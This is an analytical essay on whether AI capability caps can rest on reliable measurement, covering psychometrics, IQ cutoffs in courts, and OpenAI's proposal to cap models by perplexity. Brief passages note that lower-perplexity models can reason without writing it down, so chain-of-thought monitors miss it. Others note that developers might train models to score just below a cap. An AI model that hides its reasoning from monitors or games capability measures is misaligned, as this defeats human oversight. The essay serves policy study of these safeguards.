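# Can intelligence be measured reliably enough to set capability caps for AI systems?

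## What a cap on AI capability needs from a measurement

A capability cap forbids anyone to build or use an AI system above a stated level of ability, either permanently or until the developer meets a condition, such as showing that safeguards work. It differs from a trigger threshold, at which extra duties begin, such as testing or reporting to an authority, but the system stays legal. In November 2026 the leaders of OpenAI proposed caps based on a measure they call their closest approximation of model IQ. To apply any cap, a regulator must decide whether a particular model is above or below the stated level.

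A cap and a trigger threshold can use the same number, but a cap depends much more on that number being accurate. Suppose a test overrates a weak model. Under a trigger threshold, the developer pays for some unnecessary safety testing, which will probably reveal the mistake. Under a cap, the mistake bans a harmless product, and no later stage corrects it. Lawmakers can also set a trigger threshold cautiously low, because testing too many models costs little. A cap set that low would ban many models that nobody is worried about. A company about to lose a product will also hire experts to challenge the score, or train its next model to score just below the cap.

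### Reliability and the error around a score

Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it under equivalent conditions. Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, makes this precise by treating every observed score as a true score plus an error. "True score" is a modest notion here. It is the average that a test-taker would reach over a great many repetitions of the same test, with no learning in between. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variances (variance is the usual statistical measure of spread) add up, and reliability is the share of the observed spread that comes from real differences:

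reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

A value of 1 means no error, and a value of 0 means that the scores are pure noise. From this coefficient alone a regulator cannot see how far off a single score may be. That takes the standard error of measurement, the typical distance between an observed score and the true score:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

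One minus the reliability is the share of the observed variance that is error. Multiplying that share by the observed variance gives the error variance, and its square root is the standard error in score points. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15, so with a reliability of 0.95 the standard error is 15 × √0.05, or about 3.4 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, roughly two scores in three fall within 3.4 points of the true score, and nineteen in twenty within about 6.6. A person whose true score is 100 could easily get 97 one month and 103 the next.

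The standard error is more useful than the reliability coefficient for enforcing a cap, because it depends less on which group takes the test. *The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality* (Tighe, McManus and colleagues, 2010) demonstrates this with a simulated medical exam. Of 10,000 simulated candidates who took an exam with a reliability of 0.9, 1,565 passed. When only those 1,565 took the same exam again, its reliability fell to 0.70 because they were more alike, while the standard error barely changed, from 3.07 to 3.18 percentage points. The same would happen with AI models. A benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) will have a high reliability coefficient if a developer tries it on everything from a model that fits on a phone to the strongest system in the world, but that coefficient will be nearly worthless for telling apart the few leading models,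 which are the ones a cap concerns. Even a reliability of 0.9 doesn't make results near a cutoff dependable, since 458 of the 1,565 simulated candidates who passed the exam failed it on their second attempt.

It is also less clear what counts as repeating a test when the test-taker is software. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the checks that psychologists use: giving the same test twice, comparing the items within a test, comparing two equivalent versions, and comparing the marks of different raters. These checks all carry over to AI in principle, but the paper also cites studies in which a change that people hardly notice, such as reversing the order of the questions, substantially altered a language model's answers to a personality questionnaire. Some rewordings scatter the scores, which makes the test less reliable. Others,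 such as telling the model to play a certain character, may shift the scores consistently in one direction, in which case the test may be measuring something its makers did not intend. Researchers do not yet know which prompts have which effect. It is also unclear whether a model is still the same test-taker after additional training. For a cap, that is a legal question as much as a statistical one, because a developer can alter a model the day after the test.

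### A legal line on a test score

American courts have years of experience with legal cutoffs based on a mental test. States may not execute people with an intellectual disability, and an IQ of about 70 is the usual marker. Florida made 70 a strict cutoff, so prisoners who scored higher could not present other evidence of disability. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court held the rule unconstitutional, partly because Florida treated the score as a fixed number, while the people who design IQ tests treat it as a range. Freddie Lee Hall had scored 71, which gives a range of 66 to 76 with 95% confidence. Even good tests have measurement error. The opinion cites average standard errors of 2.16 and 2.30 points for two leading IQ tests, which imply reliabilities of about 0.98.

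Repeating a test may not settle whether someone falls below a cutoff. Joseph Clifton Smith, a prisoner on Alabama's death row, took five IQ tests between 1979 and 2017 and scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74, according to WHEE's *Supreme Court narrowly spares ‘intellectually disabled’ murderer from execution*. The U.S. Supreme Court heard arguments on how courts should combine such scores, but its order in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) dismissed the case without an answer. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the methods for assessing several scores raise "complicated questions on which even experts may disagree", as Fritze (2026) reports in *Divided Supreme Court decision bars Alabama from executing an inmate*. Oklahoma sets its cutoff at 75, which leaves a margin above the customary 70 (engineers would call it a guard band), but a single score above 75 ends the inquiry. In *Fuston v. Quick*, a federal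 appeals ruling, Tymkovich (2026) left that rule standing for a prisoner with scores on both sides of the cutoff, including an 81.

A regulator of AI would have one advantage over these courts, because a model can take a test hundreds of times. Averaging a hundred independent runs cuts the random error to a tenth of what it is in a single run, but it doesn't reduce an error that every run shares. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that when people are tested, a flawed test, or one that examiners give in a consistently flawed way, can produce similar scores again and again. The regulator would also have to choose a rule for combining scores. If a model crosses the line in two runs out of fifty, its average lies below the line and its maximum above it. A capability cap should perhaps use the maximum, though then testing a model more often makes it more likely to exceed the legal limit.

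### Validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports treating a score as a measure of what it is supposed to measure. For a capability cap, that would often be general intelligence, the ability that supposedly explains performance across many different kinds of task. Its definition is disputed, which makes it harder to judge from the evidence whether a score measures it.

Content evidence concerns whether the questions cover the whole ability in sensible proportion. A "reasoning" test that consists of school mathematics leaves out most of reasoning. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, regards such gaps as a central threat to tests of language models, because researchers often choose test data for their availability. Predictive evidence concerns how scores relate to outcomes outside the test. *Beyond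 Simple Averaging* notes that IQ scores are associated with school grades, job performance and life expectancy. Convergent evidence is agreement with measures of related abilities, and discriminant evidence is the absence of agreement where there should be none. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an AI system's critical thinking score should rise with its skill in argument and much less with its spatial reasoning. Discriminant evidence is easy to forget, but it may matter most for a cap on *general* ability, because the cap would partly limit memorising if the score rose as fast with memorised test answers as with ability.

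Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what all this evidence has to add up to, and a cap looks more or less feasible depending on who is right. Freiesleben compares three accounts:

- On the causal account, which Borsboom defends, an ability must really exist in the test-taker and must cause the differences in scores. Nobody can show this at present for reasoning in a language model. Researchers who study the internal workings of models have mostly traced much narrower things, such as addition.
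- On the inferential account of Messick and Kane, the issue is whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation of the score and a particular use of it.
- On the nomological account of Cronbach and Meehl, an ability gets its meaning from a network of expected relations to other abilities and to tasks, and a test is valid if the scores show those relations.

Freiesleben prefers the network view for research on models, where the meaning of words like "reasoning" is still unsettled, but adds that it would need help from the inferential tradition when considering the legal implications of scores. That seems right for caps, because a score could fit well into a network of correlations and still be poor grounds for a ban if it does not track the specific harm lawmakers fear.

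### The same score in different test-takers

Measurement invariance means that the same score represents the same ability in different groups of people or kinds of system. The Stanford-Binet, an early American IQ test, relied heavily on verbal questions, which Akbay writes in *Psychometric Intelligence Research* could make non-native English speakers appear mentally deficient. Suppose two people both score 80 on such a test, one a native English speaker who reasons rather poorly and the other someone who reasons well but arrived in the country last year and lost points on vocabulary. The test may be perfectly repeatable for both, and then retesting would give the newcomer the same misleading score.

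The gap could be much wider between people and language models. Psychologists treat quick thinking as one sign of intelligence in people, but small language models typically run faster than large ones, and Wang and colleagues point out that this does not make them more intelligent. They suggest borrowing a fairness check called differential item functioning. The tester compares members of two groups with the same overall ability and looks for questions on which one group still does better. The groups can be people and AI systems, or different AI systems. But matching them on ability usually means trusting most of the test already. If one developer has trained its model on material resembling the entire test, no single question will stand out.

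The problem is easy to miss when people use the same words. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), an account of a workshop on AI measurement, describes what psychologists call the jingle fallacy, which is assuming two things are the same because they share a name. Researchers at the workshop walked to different parts of a room to show how far they agreed with deliberately provocative statements. They had almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means for an AI system, or on whether these systems have it at all.

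### What an IQ score is

Measurement scales differ in how much information they give. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. An interval scale has equal steps but no true zero. On the Celsius scale, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length, has equal steps and a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

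An IQ score is a rank within a human population, although it looks like a point on an interval scale. The makers of a test give it to a large sample, set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, and place every later test-taker on that distribution. A score of 130 means doing better than about 98 people in 100 of the same age. It does not mean 30% more intelligence than average, and nobody has shown that the difference in intelligence between scores of 100 and 115 is the same as between 130 and 145. Lewis Terman and Maud Merrill, who revised the Stanford-Binet in 1937, knew this. Akbay explains that to get equal units, they had to assume that intelligence follows a bell curve, which they could have checked only if they already had equal units. They chose questions that made the scores fit that curve.

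Because the score is a rank, it depends on who else is in the sample and when they took the test. Average performance has risen over the generations (the Flynn effect). *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* cites professional guidelines for diagnosing intellectual disability with an outdated test, which recommend a correction of 0.3 points for every year since the test-makers collected their sample, or six points after twenty years. A sample of AI models would go out of date far sooner, and a cap at "two standard deviations above the average model" would move with every batch of new releases. A sample of people is steadier, but a rank among people can't measure how far a system exceeds the best person in the sample.

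A cap can work without an interval scale, because deciding whether a system is above or below it requires only a ranking. But a rule such as "no more than 10% above today's best model" requires equal units and a true zero, and IQ has neither.

### What the history of intelligence testing promises

Psychologists also began measuring intelligence without a definition. In 1905 Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon were trying to identify the children in Paris schools who needed special classes, and labels for mental deficiency varied from doctor to doctor. Binet knew of no definition of intelligence that he could measure. He and Simon instead assembled tasks for each age group, compared the results with teachers' assessments, dropped or changed the tasks that did not fit, and published revisions in 1908 and 1911. Binet wanted repeated measurements to agree and results to stay essentially the same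 when the examiner changed.

In the United States, Terman turned the result into a quotient, mental age divided by actual age and multiplied by 100. This quotient could change as a child grew older even if the child's standing among its peers did not. A child who stayed two standard deviations below average would score 76 at age six, 81 at ten and 84 at fourteen. In 1939 David Wechsler, who also wanted less weight on verbal questions, replaced the quotient with a score based on distance from the average for one's age. IQ tests still use this kind of score.

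Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist who helped organise the Stanford workshop, finds this history encouraging. He told Stanford HAI that a measurement science for AI does not exist yet, but that psychology once faced a similar problem and learned to infer hidden traits from patterns across many tests. Akbay finds the same history much less encouraging, and contrasts it with that of the thermometer. Early thermometers responded to both temperature and pressure. Physicists solved this problem because each better instrument improved their understanding of heat, which in turn led to better instruments. Akbay argues that intelligence testing was circular, because test-makers checked new tests against old ones, or against school marks, which reward much the same skills. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring proposed that intelligence, as a psychometric term, should mean only what the tests test.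 The tests became more reliable and less biased, but nobody learned much about what they measured.

This criticism may be too harsh about usefulness, since the score correlates with life expectancy, an outcome outside school. But it applies to the part of the precedent that caps would depend on. The history suggests that people can build workable rankings, with a known error, before they agree on a definition. It gives no reason to expect equal units, or a theory that carries over to a new kind of mind. The work also took decades, during which the test-takers remained human, whereas developers change the design and training of AI models from year to year. Institutions also acted before the science was settled. Akbay connects the misuse of IQ tests with American sterilisation laws and the restrictive Immigration Act of 1924.

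### Four questions for any proposed measure

A regulator who has to choose a measure for a cap can put the same four questions to every candidate.

1. Is the score repeatable? The answer should be a standard error near the proposed line, covering changes of wording and test version as well as repeated runs.
2. Does it measure general ability? A high score might instead reflect one narrow skill, or practice on similar questions.
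3. Does it compare different systems fairly? Two models with different designs, languages or training should get the same score only if they have the same ability.
4. Can an outsider check it? Binet's wish that a change of examiner should not matter becomes more pressing when the examiner is the company that wants to sell the model. An independent tester needs access to the model and to the exact test conditions, and should arrive at the same number within the stated error.

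## OpenAI's proposal to limit models by perplexity

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their models may become, and that they measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a cap would forbid companies from going below a stated value. His essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, also disclosed OpenAI's perplexity figures since GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, even though competitors can learn from them where the company stands.

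Before companies first use models somewhat stronger than today's best, Pachocki wants them to agree on how to evaluate such models, how to look for flaws in the argument that a model is safe, and what to publish. He also wants them to commit to a common limit and not cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another AI system reads the reasoning that a model writes before it answers and looks for signs of bad intent. *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, notes that the essay doesn't specify the value of the limit, the consequences for a company that breaks it, or who would check the measurements.

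The proposal came during a week of anxiety about AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that AI research at Anthropic had doubled in speed by October, probably because of automation, though it considered anything from a 30% speed-up to a tripling possible. News then broke that a mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) describes the essay as at least partly a response to that news, which many researchers took as a sign that AI systems may soon build their own successors.

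On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, followed with a statement of two principles: there should be limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive threshold. OpenAI calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and says that, alongside other evaluations, it is the most promising basis for such thresholds. The statement says the criteria for passing the first threshold should concern whether people can still monitor the models, but it gives no number for that threshold either.

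The comparison with IQ is loose because IQ ranks people, while the published perplexity figures cover only OpenAI's models. A limit "relative to people" would therefore need some other way to measure people.

### How log-perplexity works

A language model divides text into tokens, which are often parts of words. At every point it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A tester runs it on held-out text, meaning text that the developer kept out of the training data, and records the probability that the model gave to each token that really did come next. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

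log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens, p₁ is the probability of the first token, p₂ is the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Researchers also call this quantity cross-entropy loss, or just loss. Perplexity is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which add up to 2.30, so the loss is 0.77 per token and the perplexity is about 2.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely options. A perfect prediction of every token would give a loss of 0. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply, since a token that the model gave a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the total.

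The same probabilities determine how far the model can compress the text. An efficient code gives short labels to likely tokens and long labels to unlikely ones, and the ideal label for a token with probability p is −log₂ p bits long. The three tokens above would need 1, 2 and about 0.3 bits. Anyone who has the same model can decode the file, because the model will produce the same probabilities again at each step. A better predictor is therefore a better compressor. At GPT-3.5's published loss of 0.986, a million tokens would take up about 178 kilobytes. At the 0.761 of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, they would take up about 137. (Both conversions assume natural logarithms, as 日本時事新聞 also does, since the essay doesn't state the base.)

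Pachocki thinks this simple process is the source of most of the intelligence in modern AI. The idea is plausible because a model that has learned what a program does can predict its next line much more easily. It also has a precedent in universal intelligence, a formal definition that ties intelligence to compression.

### The published values

OpenAI measured its models on held-out code from its own internal codebase. 日本時事新聞 lists the values from the essay's graph, with the captions that OpenAI put beside some of them:

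| Date | Model | Log-perplexity | OpenAI's caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | Fluent conversation |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | Improves by thinking before it answers |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 | |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 | |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | |
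| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | Useful programmer |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | Cybersecurity expert |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | Solved a Millennium Prize problem |
| November 2026 | Internal model | 0.732 | |

The loss fell by 0.020 in the almost two and a half years from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and by 0.127 in the eleven months from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Pachocki attributes most of this acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and only part of it to automated research.

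Mathematics is his most specific example of an ability that appeared at a particular value. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for more than a year. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, groundbreaking results began to arrive one after another when the company switched to a model at about 0.76. The caption about a Millennium Prize problem warrants more caution because the graph does not name the problem, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, considers a solution only after it has been published for two years and mathematicians have widely accepted it.

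Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. The internal model is already close to that range. It has to improve by 0.032 to reach 0.70, and OpenAI's released models improved by 0.045 in the two months between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

### The case for limiting loss

The main argument rests on Pachocki's view that surprising new abilities mostly originate in pretraining, when developers train a model to predict a very large body of text. He thinks the later steps draw those abilities out. These steps include prompting and further training, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. If he is right, a limit on pretraining also restricts abilities that nobody has thought of testing, which a list of benchmarks can't do.

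Loss has also stayed informative for longer than benchmarks have. OpenAI notes that most modern tests would make little sense for GPT-2 or GPT-3, and that by the time of GPT-4, models had largely saturated the tests from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era. A limit based on a fixed benchmark would need a new benchmark every few years, and each change would reopen the argument about where to set the limit.

A developer can read the loss during training, before there is a finished product to test. Loss usually falls along a smooth curve as models and datasets grow, and developers plan large training runs with formulas such as this one:

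loss = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), D is the number of training tokens, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. Researchers estimate A, B, α and β from smaller runs. A company could use such a curve to predict whether a planned run would cross the limit, and could stop the run early if the loss fell faster than expected.

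*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, called perplexity a natural metric to "create limits around". A METR colleague who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally, was less sure that it is exactly the right metric but considered it much better than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on perplexity would still apply to a company that learned to train an equally good predictor with a tenth of the computing power, whether people or AI systems had done the research.

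The most directly relevant evidence concerns monitoring. 日本時事新聞 writes that OpenAI found, in a research report of 10 November, that models with lower perplexity are better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. This matters because chain-of-thought monitors can only catch what a model writes down. OpenAI cautioned that perplexity is an imperfect measure of how easily people can monitor a model. But if lawmakers fear models that can reason without writing it down, a limit based on perplexity may be sensible even if perplexity turns out to be a mediocre measure of intelligence.

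### Comparing models that divide text differently

Log-perplexity is an average per token, and companies use different tokenizers to divide text into tokens. On the day the essay appeared, David Manheim objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. The extra tokens lower the log-perplexity of Anthropic's models, so they would look much closer to any fixed limit than they should.

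Some invented numbers show the size of the problem. Model A and model B predict the same text of 1,000 bytes (a byte is about one character of English), and they do it equally well:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss on the text | 200 | 200 |
| Number of tokens | 250 | 325 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Loss per byte | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A limit of 0.70 per token would ban model B and allow model A, even though both would compress the text to the same size. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes fixes this, because the number of bytes does not depend on the tokenizer. A limit of 0.70 per token for model A corresponds to 0.175 per byte, which is 0.54 per token for model B. Under the per-byte limit, both models are permitted by the same margin.

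The problem can also arise within one company, because a change of vocabulary is enough to change perplexity, according to the notes in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*. OpenAI replaced its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the new tokenizer split OpenAI's code into 3% fewer tokens. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then equal 0.877 in the old units, a correction of 0.027, which is larger than the whole published improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

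Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, arguing OpenAI's side, replied that the essay was not a specific proposal and that an adjustment would not be hard. They are right that the adjustment is easy to calculate. Manheim answered that a company acting in good faith should not leave it to its rivals to explain why a rule must be adjusted to be fair.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, supported OpenAI's proposal and announced that his company's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's evaluation set, close to the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Head Topics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱*. So two companies can use the same test text if they cooperate, but Suleyman also said that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

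A cap on loss per byte must also specify which text to use. OpenAI's figures come from code, and Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki concedes a score on code is a bad guide to how capable early models like GPT-2 and GPT-3 were overall. The same might be true of some future models. A model that specialises in biology, for example, could predict OpenAI's code badly and still be dangerous in a laboratory. If OpenAI trains its models on the rest of its codebase, that training will also have exposed them to naming habits and internal tools that a rival's model hasn't seen. This would hurt OpenAI under a cap, because the rule forbids models that score too well.

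Contamination, the presence of test text in the training data, is another source of error, and measuring loss per byte does not correct it. Suppose a model would have a loss of 0.80 without contamination, but has memorised 5% of the test text and predicts that part almost perfectly. Its loss drops to 0.76, the level at which OpenAI says the mathematical results began, without any gain in ability.

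Keeping the text private protects against contamination but prevents outsiders from checking the result. OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of company code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and a company has good reasons to keep such code from competitors. An independent body could perhaps keep a secret collection of newly written text and run every company's models on it. The body would need the pretrained models, since later training changes a model's predictions, but developers of closed models seldom share those with outsiders.

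A small test set also makes the measured loss less precise. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible, and notes OpenAI's admission that it has only a small amount of held-out data. Running the same model on the same text again would not reveal the sampling error, because the loss would be practically the same, but testing it on different text would. If single tokens had losses with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the test set were worth 100,000 independent tokens, the standard error would be 1.5/√100,000, or about 0.005, which is the entire difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The fall of 0.127 since GPT-5.2 is much too large to be sampling error, though it might have a systematic cause, such as newer models having trained on more code that resembles the test set.

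### Lower loss and greater ability

Evidence from earlier language models suggests that lower perplexity goes with greater ability. On 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, perplexity strongly predicted how well a model could learn a task from examples in the prompt, regardless of the model's size. It predicted behaviour better than size or the amount of training computation did. But those models answered immediately, while today's leading models reason at length first.

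Pachocki lists this gap among the weaknesses of his own measure. In a passage that Mint's *Explained* quotes, he writes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower perplexity, even though it leads to "a drastic increase in capabilities". In his table, GPT-4o and o1 both have a value of 0.904, and GPT-4.1 and o3 both have 0.902. A limit on loss would therefore treat the models in each pair the same, although OpenAI trained o1 and o3, but not the other two, to reason at length before answering.

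The graph shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period must have come almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models. He still thinks the measure is useful as one of several.

For GPT-4.5, the ranking by loss is the reverse of the ranking by capability. Its loss of 0.876 was the lowest of any OpenAI model for a year, yet many people found it disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes a data analyst who believes that OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5, which came out six months later, used less computing power for pretraining. If a government had set a cap at a loss of 0.88 in January 2025, it would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

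The figures for 2026 fit the proposal much better, since loss and ability improved together. But they come from a single company, which was presumably improving its reinforcement learning in the same months, and a list of fourteen values is not enough to separate the effect of lower loss from that of better reinforcement learning. Outsiders could begin to separate them if OpenAI published each pretrained model's loss and its abilities before and after reinforcement learning.

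A model that predicts text better is also not necessarily more accurate about the world, an objection PYMNTS reports from researchers at Google DeepMind. For instance, many web pages repeat the same popular mistake, and a model lowers its loss on them by predicting the mistake.

Information theory, the mathematics behind compression, has a related problem. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the standard notion of information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power and fails to single out the useful content in data. For example, a random password in a file of code adds a lot to the loss, but no amount of intelligence would help predict it. Averaging the loss over tokens makes this worse, because a slight improvement on very common tokens, such as brackets, can lower the average as much as a big improvement on the few lines that require understanding.

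### Choosing the number

To set a cap, a regulator has to know roughly what a model can do at each value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, said that nobody had predicted where on the graph's axis each capability would appear. Pachocki largely agrees, writing that it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those values. He extrapolated the window of 0.68 to 0.70 from recent progress. A cap at 0.70 could come too late if the feared ability appears at 0.72, or it could ban several generations of harmless models.

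The Direct Approach of Barnett and Besiroglu was an earlier attempt to calculate ability from loss. As *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains, it measures how much text a model can write before an ideal judge can tell that it is not human. Each token gives the judge, on average, evidence roughly equal to the gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss. If the gap is 0.01 and the judge requires odds of 100 to 1, whose natural logarithm is 4.6, the judge needs about 460 tokens. Halving the gap doubles that number. Liu used this method to estimate that a scaled-up GPT able to write human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. Less than three years later, OpenAI reported its mathematical results. Imitating a whole paper perfectly is a different task from proving a theorem, so these results don't cleanly refute the estimate,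 but a regulator who had relied on it would have felt safe for far too long.

Another problem is that nobody knows the floor on loss, which depends on how much of OpenAI's code is inherently unpredictable. Pachocki expects that close to the floor, smaller gains in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. Lowering the loss from 0.732 to 0.70 removes 14% of the remaining avoidable loss if the floor is 0.50, but 39% if the floor is 0.65. Equal steps in loss therefore can't represent equal steps in ability, and a rule that lowered the limit by 0.03 a year would allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

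Researchers are trying to estimate the floor. *Know Your Limits* (2025) gives a method for estimating the inherent uncertainty of individual tokens, and reports that models trained down to that level generalise better than models trained without regard to it. Good estimates for a test text would also help enforcement, because a model that scored clearly below the floor would almost certainly have seen the text before.

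### What a limit on pretraining would leave open

Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Manheim's post, asked whether OpenAI would allow all post-training (everything after pretraining) under its limit. He also objected to capping finished models, because companies would keep accumulating better training methods, and anyone who stole them could suddenly end the pause. He added that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to continue, which makes it hard to say when the limit should move. He would prefer to cap computing power. He also thought it was easy to raise a model's perplexity deliberately while barely reducing the abilities that matter. Manheim thought most other plausible metrics were easier to game, but he agreed that a limit on pretraining alone is "fundamentally insufficient".

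In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a simple version in which companies train no model with a lower perplexity than today's for at least a few months. They think this would be good, though less good than other ways to slow development, and they would include perplexity limits as one part of a larger scheme.

Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic to publish its own figures or explain why it considered the metric a poor one. Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), released the company's pretraining loss curve, which also falls over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One is that it does not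 depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

OpenAI's proposal allows for a remedy because it includes perplexity "and other measurements". A rule could set a limit on loss and also require the finished model to pass a test. Whenever a company improved a model without lowering its loss, as OpenAI did with o1, enforcement would depend entirely on the test of the finished model.

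## A single general score computed from many benchmarks

Testers run each new model on dozens of benchmarks in mathematics, programming, science and office work. The results are hard to add up because 60% may be an excellent score on one benchmark and a poor one on another. A cap on finished models needs a single verdict, and the usual way to reach one is to combine the results into a general score. This makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Psychologists found more than a century ago that people's results on mental tests follow this pattern. They summarise it with a general factor, a single statistical dimension extracted from the correlations among the tests.

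### Extracting a general factor

Suppose a few hundred models take three benchmarks, and every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.8 (1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation). A statistician first rescales the scores so that each benchmark has a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 3. The next step is to find the weighted sum of the three scores that spreads the models out the most, using weights whose squares add up to 1. The benchmarks are interchangeable in this example, so the best weights are equal, and the variance of the sum is

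(1 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.8) / 3 = 2.6

The three ones are the variances of the benchmarks, and the 6 appears because each of the three pairs counts twice. This one dimension accounts for 2.6 of the 3 units of variance, or about 87%.

Strictly speaking, the calculation gives the first principal component. Factor analysis describes only the variance that the benchmarks share, which excludes measurement error and anything else specific to one benchmark. In the example, one factor would explain all of the shared variance and 80% of the total variance. Researchers report both kinds of percentage, so figures from different papers are often not comparable.

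The 87% share follows arithmetically from the correlations and doesn't explain them. It describes how models differ from one another, so it isn't evidence that any single model contains a component called general intelligence.

### The general factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor in results from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They started with 3,862 models and kept 591, because many were near copies. Their twelve tests were meant to represent four human abilities: solving unfamiliar problems, mathematical knowledge, reading, and knowledge of particular subjects.

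All the correlations were positive, and they averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human mental tests. The general factor accounted for 66% of the total variance, whereas in people it usually accounts for 40 to 50%.

Part of the difference probably comes from the tests. Three of the twelve covered subject knowledge and correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, so they were practically one test counted three times. None of the twelve measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Some tests had thousands of questions, which leaves very little random error to weaken the correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than in people. The four abilities did not separate as Ilić and Gignac had expected, and the only narrower factor they found combined reading with subject knowledge.

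Ilić and Gignac called their result "artificial general ability" because they were unsure whether it was intelligence or achievement. Gignac had earlier helped write a definition of intelligence that requires the task to be new to the test-taker. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text, so a high score may reflect how much a model has already learned. Ilić and Gignac recall a test that the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed in 2011, after IBM's Watson program won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Experts on human intelligence would write completely new IQ tests, and in the harder version the program could use only the algorithms it already had.

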